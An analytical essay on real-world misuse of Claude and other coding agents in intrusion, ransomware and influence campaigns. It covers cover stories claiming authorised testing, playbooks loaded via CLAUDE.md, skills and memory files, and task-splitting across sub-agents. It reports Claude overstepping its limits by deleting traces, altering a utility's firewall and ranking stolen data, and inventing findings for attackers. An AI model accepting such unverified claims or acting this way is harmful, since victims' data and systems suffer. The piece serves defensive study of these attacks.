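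Alternatively, ordinary software may have contained the plan. Anthropic also describes Claude as an execution engine inside a larger automated system, whose "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Its shorter post says the attackers themselves broke the work into small tasks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, says the same, but its entry follows Anthropic's account and isn't independent evidence. Klein's description of an operator clicking a button also fits a conventional program that calls Claude.

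It seems most likely that a program ran fixed stages in a fixed order, waiting for a person between them, and that Claude planned the work within each stage without necessarily seeing the whole campaign. Such a program is easy to write. It is much harder to write one that decides what to try next on an unfamiliar network, so a language model would be useful for that part.

The claim that context lasted for days doesn't establish how much any one instance of Claude knew, since something outside the model must have saved the text and sent it back later. The structured files are an obvious candidate. An instance could read the history of the attack if the framework gave it the complete file, but would have known very little if it received only the few lines its task required, even though "Claude", meaning all the instances together, had kept the context.

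Anthropic's description allows a rough reconstruction of what different instances might have had in front of them:

| Instance | What its context probably held | What it could have worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, if Claude had that role | The target, the plan and the sub-agents' results | That this was a full intrusion, but not whether the owner had agreed |
| Sub-agent scanning one system | An address and a tool | Very little |
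| Sub-agent testing passwords | Credentials and a list of services | That the passwords might belong to somebody else |
| Instance searching a victim's database | The login, the records and a request to rank them | That someone wanted the contents for intelligence |
| Instance documenting the attack | Results from every stage | Most of the story, apart from who the user was |

The database example is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of innocent-looking tasks. Over several hours, the agent logged in with harvested credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the data by its intelligence value. Anthropic describes this as one continuous sequence. If a single instance did all of it, that instance had plenty of evidence of harm in its context. Dividing the sequence among several instances would have helped the attackers less than it did with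 scanning, because a request to create a backdoor account is suspicious by itself.

The group also used a cover story. Anthropic says the operators had to convince Claude to take part and did so through role-play. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. According to Anthropic's shorter post, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both accounts, the operators presented the work as defensive testing. Some instances of Claude probably saw more than harmless tasks, because otherwise the group would have had little to explain.

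Graham testified that the attackers deceived the model "in some instances" and set up the many accounts after they had convinced it to comply. They might have used the cover story on instances of the model that had information about a whole intrusion, and relied on splitting the work for instances that had information about only part of one.

As in the extortion case, the cover story fits the early stages better than the late ones. Testers may need to show that they could have reached sensitive data, but a client who wants better defences has no obvious use for its own data ranked by intelligence value. An instance that had read both the cover story and the request for that ranking had grounds to doubt the story.

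The list of targets would have been even more revealing, because few honest firms test technology companies and several countries' government agencies at the same time. But Claude kept a separate context for each campaign, so it may be that no instance saw the whole list, though Anthropic could see it after connecting the accounts.

If an instance of Claude held GTG-1002's plan, better refusal training might have led it to reject an unsupported claim of authorisation and refuse at the start, leaving the sub-agents with nothing to do. If a conventional program held the plan, Claude had fewer chances to detect the harm, mainly during the database work and record-keeping. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which arrangement the group used, and it doesn't report how often any instance refused.

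The case also complicates the chat-turn hypothesis. In a framework like this one, attackers can have software write a bland message in place of the user's. A model that judged mainly by that message would have been easy to fool, but so would a model that properly weighed its whole context, if that context contained only a cover story and a routine task.

### Invented findings

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Anthropic says Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and reported critical discoveries that were public information. The operators had to check every claimed result. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and Graham told Congress that the checking reduced the operation's effectiveness.

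Splitting the work probably made the errors harder to catch. A sub-agent that receives a password and a short task cannot tell that an earlier instance invented the password. It will report a failed login, and the orchestrator has to decide whether the password was false, the service was down or the account had been closed. An invented discovery could do more damage, because the framework might spend hours pursuing it before a person looked at the results.

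The errors also mean that the agent could have done a smaller share of the useful work than the figure of 80 to 90% suggests. Anthropic derived the figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. These measure how much the agent did, so an hour spent pursuing a false lead counts as much as an hour spent breaking in.

### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers criticised the report, most often for its lack of evidence. Threat reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none and didn't name any of the tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing systems could detect the techniques. A specialist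 who writes as djnn complained that hardly any of it was verifiable, according to a roundup of the criticism in The Stack.

Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them to the general public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other frontier AI labs. This partly answers Beaumont, since some defenders did receive indicators they could act on. But private sharing doesn't help a hospital or small company without such an agreement, and outsiders can't check the account. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer, according to the excerpt of its article in the AI Incident Database.

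It seems Anthropic could have published more. The Stack points out that a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had released a report on a suspected Chinese group using language models, and that report included indicators. Anthropic might have had reasons to be more cautious, such as not wanting to show the attackers how it had found them, but Klein didn't give that reason in the interview.

MITRE's later entry fills one of the gaps djnn listed by matching each reported action to a standard category of attack, which makes the case easier to compare with others. But the categories are broad (scanning, account discovery, use of valid accounts) and don't include addresses or file fingerprints from the operation.

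Critics also doubted that the agent could have worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. This is a fair question about refusals, but Tentler treated the figure as a success rate. Anthropic was estimating the agent's share of the work, which could be high even if most of the agent's attempts failed.

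A better objection is that Anthropic keeps changing what the percentage is a share of. It is a share of tactical work in the full report and of the whole campaign in the shorter post. Graham's testimony uses both the campaign's tasks and the work that previously required humans. Building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part, belongs to the campaign but not to its tactical work, so the claim about tactical work is the easiest to defend. The two timed examples also give that claim some support, since the person accounts for at most about 14% of the combined time and possibly less than 1%. However, Anthropic chose those examples and doesn't say how typical they are.

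The request rate doesn't show whether Claude or the framework was making the decisions. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, so software was sending the requests. Nobody disputes that, and a simple script could send them just as fast.

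Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how the chains of agents had worked, and how often people had intervened. She asked to see prompts, code samples and failures. The same material would help show what information each instance had.

There is less disagreement about novelty than the tone of the debate suggests. Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic claims an increase in speed and scale. Critics can reasonably object that the low success rate makes that increase less important. SC Media put the rate at roughly 10 to 17%, taking a "handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets, and suggested that either good defences or the limits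 of the AI could explain it. Ars Technica asked whether a more traditional operation would have succeeded more often, but there is no public figure for comparison. A lower rate might still have suited the group if one operator could attempt far more targets than before.

Anthropic has only partly explained why it attributes the espionage to China, and Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. He cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though working hours are easy to fake. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

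Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She argued that a Chinese state group could have used a private model and avoided a company with the resources to catch it. She thought the group may have wanted publicity as a message to Washington. Graham's explanation was that American models were the best available, and he used this to argue for keeping restrictions on chip exports to China.

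Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Meta had released such models, so he had an interest in the argument too. In testimony a month later, Graham did use the case to support policies Anthropic favoured, including permanent government testing of models. This is a good reason to want outside confirmation of the details, particularly the percentage. It is weaker evidence that the intrusions didn't happen, since Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities, who could contradict an invented attack.

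## Mexican government agencies and a ransomware affiliate: claims of authorised testing, 2025–2026

Anthropic's accounts of the two 2025 operations left out almost everything the attackers typed and didn't report how often Claude refused. The Israeli startup Gambit Security has since described two sets of intrusions in which Claude refused, then did the work after the operator changed something. One attacker used Claude Code against Mexican government bodies from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Another, a suspected affiliate of the ransomware group The Gentlemen, used it against at least six organisations in June 2026. Both claimed to be doing authorised testing, which Claude could not confirm.

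### The breach in Mexico

Gambit found the Mexican case while searching online for evidence hackers had left exposed. One discovery contained long conversations with Claude about government systems, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published a first account in February and a technical report on 10 April.

Gambit published its February account around the time it launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make the case sound dramatic. Still, the evidence is better than for either of the 2025 operations. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also describes the campaign, drawing on files and Claude logs from a server the attacker controlled. Oasis published that server's internet address, the kind of detail critics had wanted from Anthropic's report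 on GTG-1002.

Some of the figures changed as the investigation went on:

| | Earlier accounts | April report and coverage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations breached | Ten government agencies and a financial institution | Nine government agencies |
| Duration | About a month | About seven weeks |
| Prompts from the attacker | More than 1,000 | 1,088 |
| Commands run by the AI | Thousands | 5,317 |
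| Sessions on victims' systems | Not given | 34 |

Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Nine is probably the better number, since Gambit had studied the material for longer by April. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* directly quotes the passage of Gambit's report that describes the prompts, commands and sessions.

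Hackread also says that Claude Code ran around 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* applies the same figure to the vaguer "remote hack activity". If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, the attacker or some other program ran about 1,800 more, but neither account gives a total. Like Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, this figure measures a share of the activity and doesn't show who made the decisions.

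The number of prompts is a better indication of how closely the operator was involved. The operator averaged 32 prompts per session and about 120 per agency, with roughly five commands for each prompt. In the GTG-1002 campaigns, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Prompts and critical decisions measure different things, but this attacker clearly spent a lot of time at the keyboard, and the model received over a thousand typed messages that it could assess. Most accounts describe one person, although Live Science describes a small group.

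Claude wrote exploits, mapped networks and worked on gaining higher privileges. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the harvested server data. A custom program of 17,550 lines sent GPT-4.1 data from 305 internal servers, and the model returned 2,597 reports. The attacker then used those reports to set tasks for new Claude sessions, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Because the attacker split the work this way, GPT-4.1 described networks without accessing them and Claude started with much of the analysis already done, so neither company could see the whole operation in its own records.

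Gambit says the attacker reached 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million civil records in Mexico City. Mexico has about 130 million people, so these are counts of records, not people.

### What Claude refused, and in what order

The attacker began on 27 December by writing to Claude in Spanish. The prompts told it to act as an expert hacker and presented the work as part of a bug bounty, a programme in which an organisation rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its systems. Claude warned the user about apparent malicious intent and, according to Oasis, refused at first, citing its safety policies.

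The attacker then added rules to the request, including one telling Claude to delete logs and command history. According to VentureBeat, this made Claude push back harder. In a transcript that Gambit gave to reporters, Claude wrote, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," and added that a real bug bounty requires testers to document what they do.

Claude answered well. It couldn't check whether the attacker had joined a bug bounty, but it recognised that the request didn't fit how bug bounties work. It identified the harm from the typed conversation, without needing evidence from a victim's server or a later command.

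The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written playbook. Gambit says this got past the model's guardrails, and Live Science reports that the process took 40 minutes.

According to Hackread, a 1,084-line hacking manual contained instructions for the AI to hide the attacker's tracks by automatically deleting history files. The manual and the playbook are probably the same document. If so, Claude accepted this behaviour as one item in a long technical text, just after identifying it as a sign of bad faith.

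Claude continued to refuse some requests despite the playbook. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote in the April report that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to generate specific tools. Hackread says the attacker responded by rephrasing the commands. Neither Hackread nor Live Science reports how many of the 1,088 prompts Claude refused, so their coverage doesn't show whether refusals were rare or common.

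Claude also agreed to requests that were hard to mistake for testing. Thomson Reuters describes a prompt asking it for a simple web application that could look up people's tax information. The wording suggested that the attacker had little technical knowledge. The attacker then used the application to develop a script that produced false tax certificates containing real taxpayers' data, though without a valid digital seal. Bug bounties pay for reports of flaws, and a lookup service for stolen records adds nothing to such a report. As in the GTG-2002 extortion case, the cover story no longer explained the work by this stage, but Claude still complied with a plainly worded request.

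### Whether the playbook was in a file

Most accounts say only that the attacker "provided" the playbook or "fed" it to Claude. Check Point says that after the early refusals, the attacker pasted a large penetration-testing cheatsheet into CLAUDE.md in the project's root, and that later sessions inherited its rules and techniques. The attacker didn't have to get past the refusals again each time.

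Check Point credits other researchers with recovering the material, so its detailed account is second-hand. Oasis examined logs but doesn't mention the file. It attributes Claude's cooperation to the role-play and to repeated changes in the scenario. The two explanations are compatible if the attacker got the model to cooperate through repeated attempts in conversation, then saved the successful text to the file.

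The order matters because Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when a session starts. The file could have caused the first success only if the attacker saved it and opened a new session within those 40 minutes, which is easily possible. But Hackread describes the bug bounty claim and the manual as part of what looks like a single session. In that case, Claude first read the manual in the conversation, and the file explains only why the jailbreak kept working after the first success.

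Check Point's best evidence for the file's influence comes from the civil registry. In later sessions, after gaining full control of a server there, Claude extracted password data and cleaned up timestamps, among other steps, without being prompted. Check Point considers these steps consistent with the cheatsheet. Cleaning up timestamps hides evidence, which Claude had objected to doing early on when the attacker asked for it in the chat.

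Both the chat-turn hypothesis and the idea that models follow project files too obediently predict something like this contrast, but any of three other changes could also have made Claude more cooperative. The attacker had replaced a list of demands with something that looked like professional reference material, the new sessions didn't contain the earlier argument, and Claude was already working inside a system it had helped to break into. To test whether the text's location mattered, researchers would need to put the same manual in the chat of a fresh session and see whether Claude behaved differently.

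The manual's length also slightly weakens the explanation that Claude was obeying it. At 1,084 lines, it was more than five times as long as Anthropic recommends for a CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic warns that Claude follows long files less reliably. The manual may have influenced Claude less through its instructions than by filling the context with the vocabulary of security work.

Check Point goes further than its evidence when it writes in its summary that such files "redefine the model behaviour at the architecture level". CLAUDE.md changes what the model reads, not how it is built or trained. Sela's description also suggests that Claude still refused some requests in sessions that had loaded the file.

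### The denials and the companies' statements

Several of the named victims dispute that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no breaches or unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached and said that only federal networks were affected. The tax authority first gave no comment, but according to a later version of the news story in the AI Incident Database, it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The other bodies didn't comment. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though it isn't clear whether they meant this campaign.

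Some of these denials are less convincing than others. Oasis found files that it thought might come from a tax administration system, in a folder whose name includes the tax authority's initials. It also found evidence of full control over one target system. A review of access logs is less reassuring than usual because the attacker's manual covered hiding traces, although the attacker may not have been able to alter every log the authority kept.

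Oasis's published list of targets, which may be incomplete, includes neither the electoral institute nor Jalisco, so this second source doesn't clearly confirm the breaches that both bodies deny. Jalisco's denial sharply contradicts Gambit, which describes control of the state's whole server system and access to 37 database servers, some with health records and data on victims of domestic violence. It seems likely that the intrusions were real but that the exact list of victims is less certain than the headlines suggest.

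Anthropic didn't dispute Gambit's main claims. A representative told reporters that the company had investigated them, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative said the user had probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude had still refused some demands during the campaign. Anthropic added that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

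This is more than Anthropic said about refusals in either of its own 2025 case studies. The account of continuous probing also suggests that some of the success came from persistence, which the playbook story tends to hide. An attacker who tries many approaches and keeps the one that works will end up with a successful document, and outsiders may then think the document itself was unusually powerful.

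OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to use its models in violation of its policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. The claim of refusal is hard to reconcile with 2,597 finished reports. Gambit also says that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chance of detection. OpenAI made its statement in February, before the technical report, and may have meant only the requests it had recognised as attempts at hacking. A request to summarise a server's configuration looks like ordinary IT work, so it may not have triggered a refusal.

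### An affiliate of The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen sell ransomware as a service. The group's administrator builds the software and runs the payment system, and affiliates break into organisations and deploy the ransomware. Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026) reports that affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with an industry standard of 80%. It cites Check Point's count of at least 332 published victims since the group began in mid-2025.

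Gambit linked one suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen to break-ins at six organisations in late June 2026 and to two earlier ones. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), the victims included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, food services, manufacturing and IT. Gambit has only medium confidence in the affiliate's link to the group. Affiliates also act independently of the group and sometimes against it. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one who ran a parallel leak site during the extortion of two dozen victims. The case is therefore better evidence about one operator than about how the group works.

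The operator used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude wrote and ran commands to explore networks and break into systems, and identified the important servers. When the operator asked which of one victim's databases were most important, Claude ranked them and pointed to the production database and the store of client documents. It then prepared copies of two databases for removal, transferred one to the operator's machine, and deleted that copy from the victim's server.

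During another intrusion, Claude stopped after recognising that it was working on a live production system and that nobody had confirmed the owner's permission. When the operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission to test the target for vulnerabilities, and repeated the request, Claude complied.

Claude rightly objected that authorisation was unconfirmed, but then accepted the operator's unsupported claim to have it. Help Net Security doesn't mention a project instruction file, a skill or a memory file in this case. As far as the published account shows, the operator made the claim in the conversation and didn't need anything more elaborate.

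The case also shows that misplaced trust can cause harm beyond data theft. At the Australian utility, an energy company, Claude tried to change the firewall's settings. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which the firewall became unreachable. Authorised testers would normally agree with the owner beforehand on what they could safely change. Without such an agreement, an agent that treats an intrusion as an approved test may take risks the owner has not accepted.

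Gambit published a separate study on 27 August about Aurora, another ransomware operation. Its members used Claude Sonnet through Cursor, a different coding agent, against ten victims between April and May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* doesn't report any refusals or a cover story. The attackers gave the agent passwords or an existing route into the network, and some of the tasks were routine for administrators, such as checking a user's rights. Most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt, so errors may have hindered the attackers more than refusals did.

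### Claims that cost nothing to make

How much should a claim of authorisation reassure a model? That depends on who makes it. If C is the claim, then after hearing it

odds of an attacker = prior odds × P(C | attacker) / P(C | tester)

Suppose 100 people ask an agent to break into a live system, of whom 90 are real testers and 10 are criminals. Of the testers, 72 mention their authorisation and the rest don't think to. If half the criminals also claim authorisation, they are 5 of the 77 people who do, or 6.5%. That is below the 10% of criminals among everyone asking, so the claim is mildly reassuring. If every criminal has learned to make the claim, they are 10 of the 82 people making it, or 12.2%, which is slightly above 10%, so the claim is no longer reassuring.

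These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. A statement that is easy for anyone to make can separate honest users from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones don't make it, and in 2026 some were making it. The same Gambit research that covered The Gentlemen's suspected affiliate describes Zerofot, an unrelated operation that collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials between April and May. Its operator built the main tool with Codex and Claude Code. To keep Codex from refusing, the operator told it that the work was for an authorised practice exercise.

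Another set of logs also shows an attacker claiming authorisation. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft Campaign* reports that investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a staging server, and attributes the findings to OpenAnalysis. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the investigators say that policy objections were rare, and that the attacker responded to them by using milder wording and stressing more heavily the claim that the work was an authorised exercise.

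In one of those sessions, the attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen information might be worth, and called this security research. Claude ranked the companies with projected dollar amounts. This suggests that a claim of testing can lead a model even to estimate ransoms, which makes the end of the GTG-2002 case a little less puzzling.

The investigators remark that a legitimate exercise and a ransomware attack often differ only in who pays for the report. Most of the technical steps are the same in both, but a client doesn't need an estimate of how much ransom its data could bring.

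A model could look for that kind of mismatch even though it can't verify the claim. Claiming to be in a bug bounty implies that the organisation runs one, that its rules cover the target, and that the tester will report the flaw and leave the data alone. Claude checked for this in December when it objected to deleting logs. If it had kept checking, the copying of taxpayer records and the lookup service would have given it much stronger grounds for stopping than the logs did. The weakness in these cases seems to be that Claude treated authorisation as a question to settle once, usually near the start, when it had the least evidence.

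Sela says Claude asked the attacker in the Mexican case for evidence of authorisation, but a user can forge a document, and the model cannot phone anyone to check it. Control of the system does not prove authorisation either, because an intruder who has got in also has control. But a model that refused everyone without proof would turn away all 90 honest testers in the example, which would harm the organisations that rely on them. Checking testers' identities outside the model is one way to avoid these problems.

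Sellers can also build the claim of authorised testing into a product. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a commercial phishing platform that uses language models to read stolen email and draft fraudulent messages. Its built-in prompts, which the buyer never sees, describe this work as part of approved security tests. The platform uses openly available Llama models rather than coding agents, and these may refuse less even without the claim. The claim serves the same purpose in these prompts as it does in a user's chat or a project file.

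### What the refusals say about files

Three of these cases show a refusal, or at least an objection, followed by compliance:

| Case | What the model objected to | What changed before it complied | Where the new text went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Deleting logs during a supposed bug bounty | A long testing manual replaced the argument | CLAUDE.md, according to Check Point |
| The Gentlemen's suspected affiliate | A live system and no confirmed permission | A new session and a claim of permission | The conversation, apparently |
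| Logs analysed by OpenAnalysis | Occasional policy violations | Milder wording and more emphasis on authorisation | The conversation, apparently |

Attackers can get harmful work done without placing their instructions beyond the reach of refusal training, as the last two rows show. In those cases, the operators rephrased the request or added a claim in the part of the context that the training is supposed to cover best, and the model went ahead. Putting text in a file may still help an attacker, and in Mexico it probably saved a lot of repetition.

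The June refusal also counts against a strong version of the chat-turn hypothesis. Claude apparently detected that it was on a live production system while carrying out the intrusion, so its behaviour depended on more than the latest typed message. It then complied after the operator typed a reassurance. This better fits the explanation that models treat claims of authorisation as true wherever they appear.

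The model may also have complied by chance. If it refuses this kind of request with a fixed probability p, whatever the user claims, the chance of a refusal followed by compliance on the next attempt is p(1 − p), which is 25% if p is one half and 9% if p is one in ten. Across six or more intrusions with many requests in each, an investigator would expect to find a few such pairs even if the claim of permission had no effect. Testing whether the claim mattered would require repeating the request in a new session without it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

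The attackers in these records are also a biased sample. Check Point notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' own security mistakes or through monitoring by the AI companies, not through the victims' defences. Attackers who leave their Claude logs on an exposed server may also type cruder requests than more careful groups would. Refusals could therefore be more common in these logs than in undiscovered operations.

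The new session in the June case may have mattered as much as the claim of authorised testing, because it discarded both the refusal and whatever Claude had found out about the system. Better judgement about claims would help in a new session, but the model would still have no record of its earlier refusal.

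## Operations run from skills, memory and doctrine files, 2026

GTG-2002, an extortionist active in 2025, kept standing instructions in a single CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several operators in the report had spread their instructions over many files. Some wrote skills for separate jobs. Others saved campaign records between sessions, kept a file for each target, or opened every session with a written doctrine.

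Four of the cases show the range:

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations targeted | Stolen student and citizen records, and access to a retailer's live systems |
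| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and one AI vendor's credentials |
| GTG-84002 | An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Coordinated posts, with no confirmed effect on policy |

Anthropic doesn't report a refusal by Claude in any of the four cases. It reports refusals in other cases in the same document, so they may have been rare in these four, but it never says there were none. It says it selected the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse.

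### Skills that ran a phishing campaign

Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and it also stole drone technology.

The group ran its phishing through Claude Code, which researched and registered domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims. Anthropic says the human "engaged primarily to modify Claude Code skills" when the workflows needed refining. As in software maintenance, the operator corrected procedures that worked badly and let the agent run them again.

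A skill's full instructions load only when the model or the user invokes it, so an attacker who divides a method among ten skills can keep most of it out of any one session. For example, a session that registers a domain doesn't need the instructions for writing the fraudulent email. Loading only the instructions in use saves space for honest programmers, but it can also leave the model with less evidence of what the work is for. Anthropic doesn't say how finely GTG-20006 divided its skills, whether they contained a cover story, or how they were worded.

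The remark about editing skills ends a passage on phishing and probably doesn't describe the whole operation. Anthropic also says that a human made each targeting decision while Claude ran commands on victims' networks, and that scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. One group apparently used three levels of supervision at once. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's general finding that humans often supervised rather than carrying out the work themselves, which fits the phishing better than the intrusions. Anthropic adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

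GTG-20006 also automated antivirus evasion. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until none did. GTG-2002's agent had also tried new disguises when the first ones failed, but an operator directed it throughout. GTG-20006 built the repetition into the workflow, so nobody had to type a new request each time a product caught the malware. A model trained to refuse based mainly on typed messages would have seen very little sign of misuse at that point, but one that considered its whole context would have seen plenty, since a model can hardly rebuild malware without reading it.

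CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count also includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning and reconnaissance, so the number of successful break-ins is probably lower.

### Campaign memory shared by many agents

GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion and its standing instructions between sessions, so any session could resume a campaign midway. A lead agent split the work among many sub-agents running in parallel, much as GTG-1002 had split tasks in 2025. Anthropic describes a team running several lines of work with shared tools and says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, but CyberScoop and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026)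 both present the operation as the work of two undergraduates.

One of those lines of work was a search for unknown flaws in network appliances, such as firewalls. A purpose-built skill decrypted the manufacturers' software, and parallel agents then examined each component. The operators had instructed these agents to require evidence for a finding and to consult the project's memory. A further step tested each attack on a copy of the product in the group's own lab.

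GTG-1002's operators had lost time to findings that Claude invented. GTG-10007 seems to have addressed the same problem with a standing instruction to provide evidence, instead of relying on a person to check each result. It isn't clear how well this worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic says the group confirmed several flaws from its wider research in its lab, but doesn't say how many of those came from this workflow.

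In the reconnaissance workflow, each sweep of the internet added its findings to the project's memory and enlarged the set of targets for the next sweep. After a few rounds, an agent could have been scanning an organisation that no person had named. A separate fleet of 13 agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including US military web pages and contract notices.

People still developed the workflows, read the output and took over when an intrusion looked promising. Anthropic says they did this hands-on work only on victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with the group's theft of citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, unless an automated workflow retrieved them.

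A campaign memory gathers the evidence of harm that skills can scatter. A list of unrelated companies and ministries, with passwords taken from them, gave any model that loaded it more reason for suspicion than a single task could. Whether Claude ever saw such a list depends on which agents received the memory. The flaw-hunting agents could evidently consult it. The lead agent in an intrusion presumably needed it too, but the sub-agents may have received only an address and a task. Anthropic doesn't describe what each agent saw.

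### A scope file for each target

The operator of GTG-50020 kept a scope file for every target and used it to start a custom workflow. Agents working in parallel looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. The workflow retested their findings, recorded the ones that still gave access in a running report, and moved on to the next target. The operator had to write the scope file, start the workflow and read the report. A second pipeline, built on an open-source testing platform, attacked web applications without supervision.

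In penetration testing, "scope" means the systems that the owner has agreed to let the tester attack. Anthropic's simulation of GTG-2002's CLAUDE.md had no scope heading. GTG-50020 had a scope file for each victim, although no victim had given permission. A model that treated such a file as a sign of legitimate work would have been relying on something the criminal could write in a few minutes.

Keeping the targets in separate files could also make the operation look more ordinary. A security firm has one scope per client, so a single file looks normal, though thirty covering one industry in the same week would not. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one method with small changes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scope files belonged to that campaign or whether they claimed to have the target owners' permission.

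The operator had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, by extortion or by selling it. Anthropic doesn't mention any payment. The operator attacked AI companies to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and according to Anthropic, every attempt failed. To get into one AI vendor, the operator planted instructions in its automated test environment and obtained the credentials held there. The operator was therefore instructing agents in two ways, as the legitimate user of the attacking agents and as an outsider hiding text where the victim's system would read it. Distrusting outside text can protect a model against hidden instructions, but not against instructions from its own user.

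### A doctrine file that named its mission

The operator of the influence operation GTG-84002, by contrast, stated the aim openly in a master doctrine file. The operator ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, which Anthropic doesn't describe as a coding agent. The file was part of the platform's setup and gave Claude the same goal across hundreds of sessions, a coordinated campaign in the region and on both sides of the Atlantic to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". It also listed the senior UAE officials who were to receive the work.

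With the mission already in place, the operator could supply a current topic and have Claude turn it into an intelligence brief, a human-rights report, a speech or a profile of someone the campaign was meant to influence. The profiles covered 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. The operator also compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

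Unlike GTG-2002's file, which gave the model a false account of the work, this one gave a true account of at least the goal, and the work continued. If there were 300 sessions and Claude refused in none of them, its refusal rate was very probably below 1%. With a 1% chance of refusing in each session, independently of the others, it would get through all 300 without a refusal only about 5% of the time. Both assumptions could be wrong, because Anthropic says only that there were "hundreds" of sessions and doesn't report the number of refusals.

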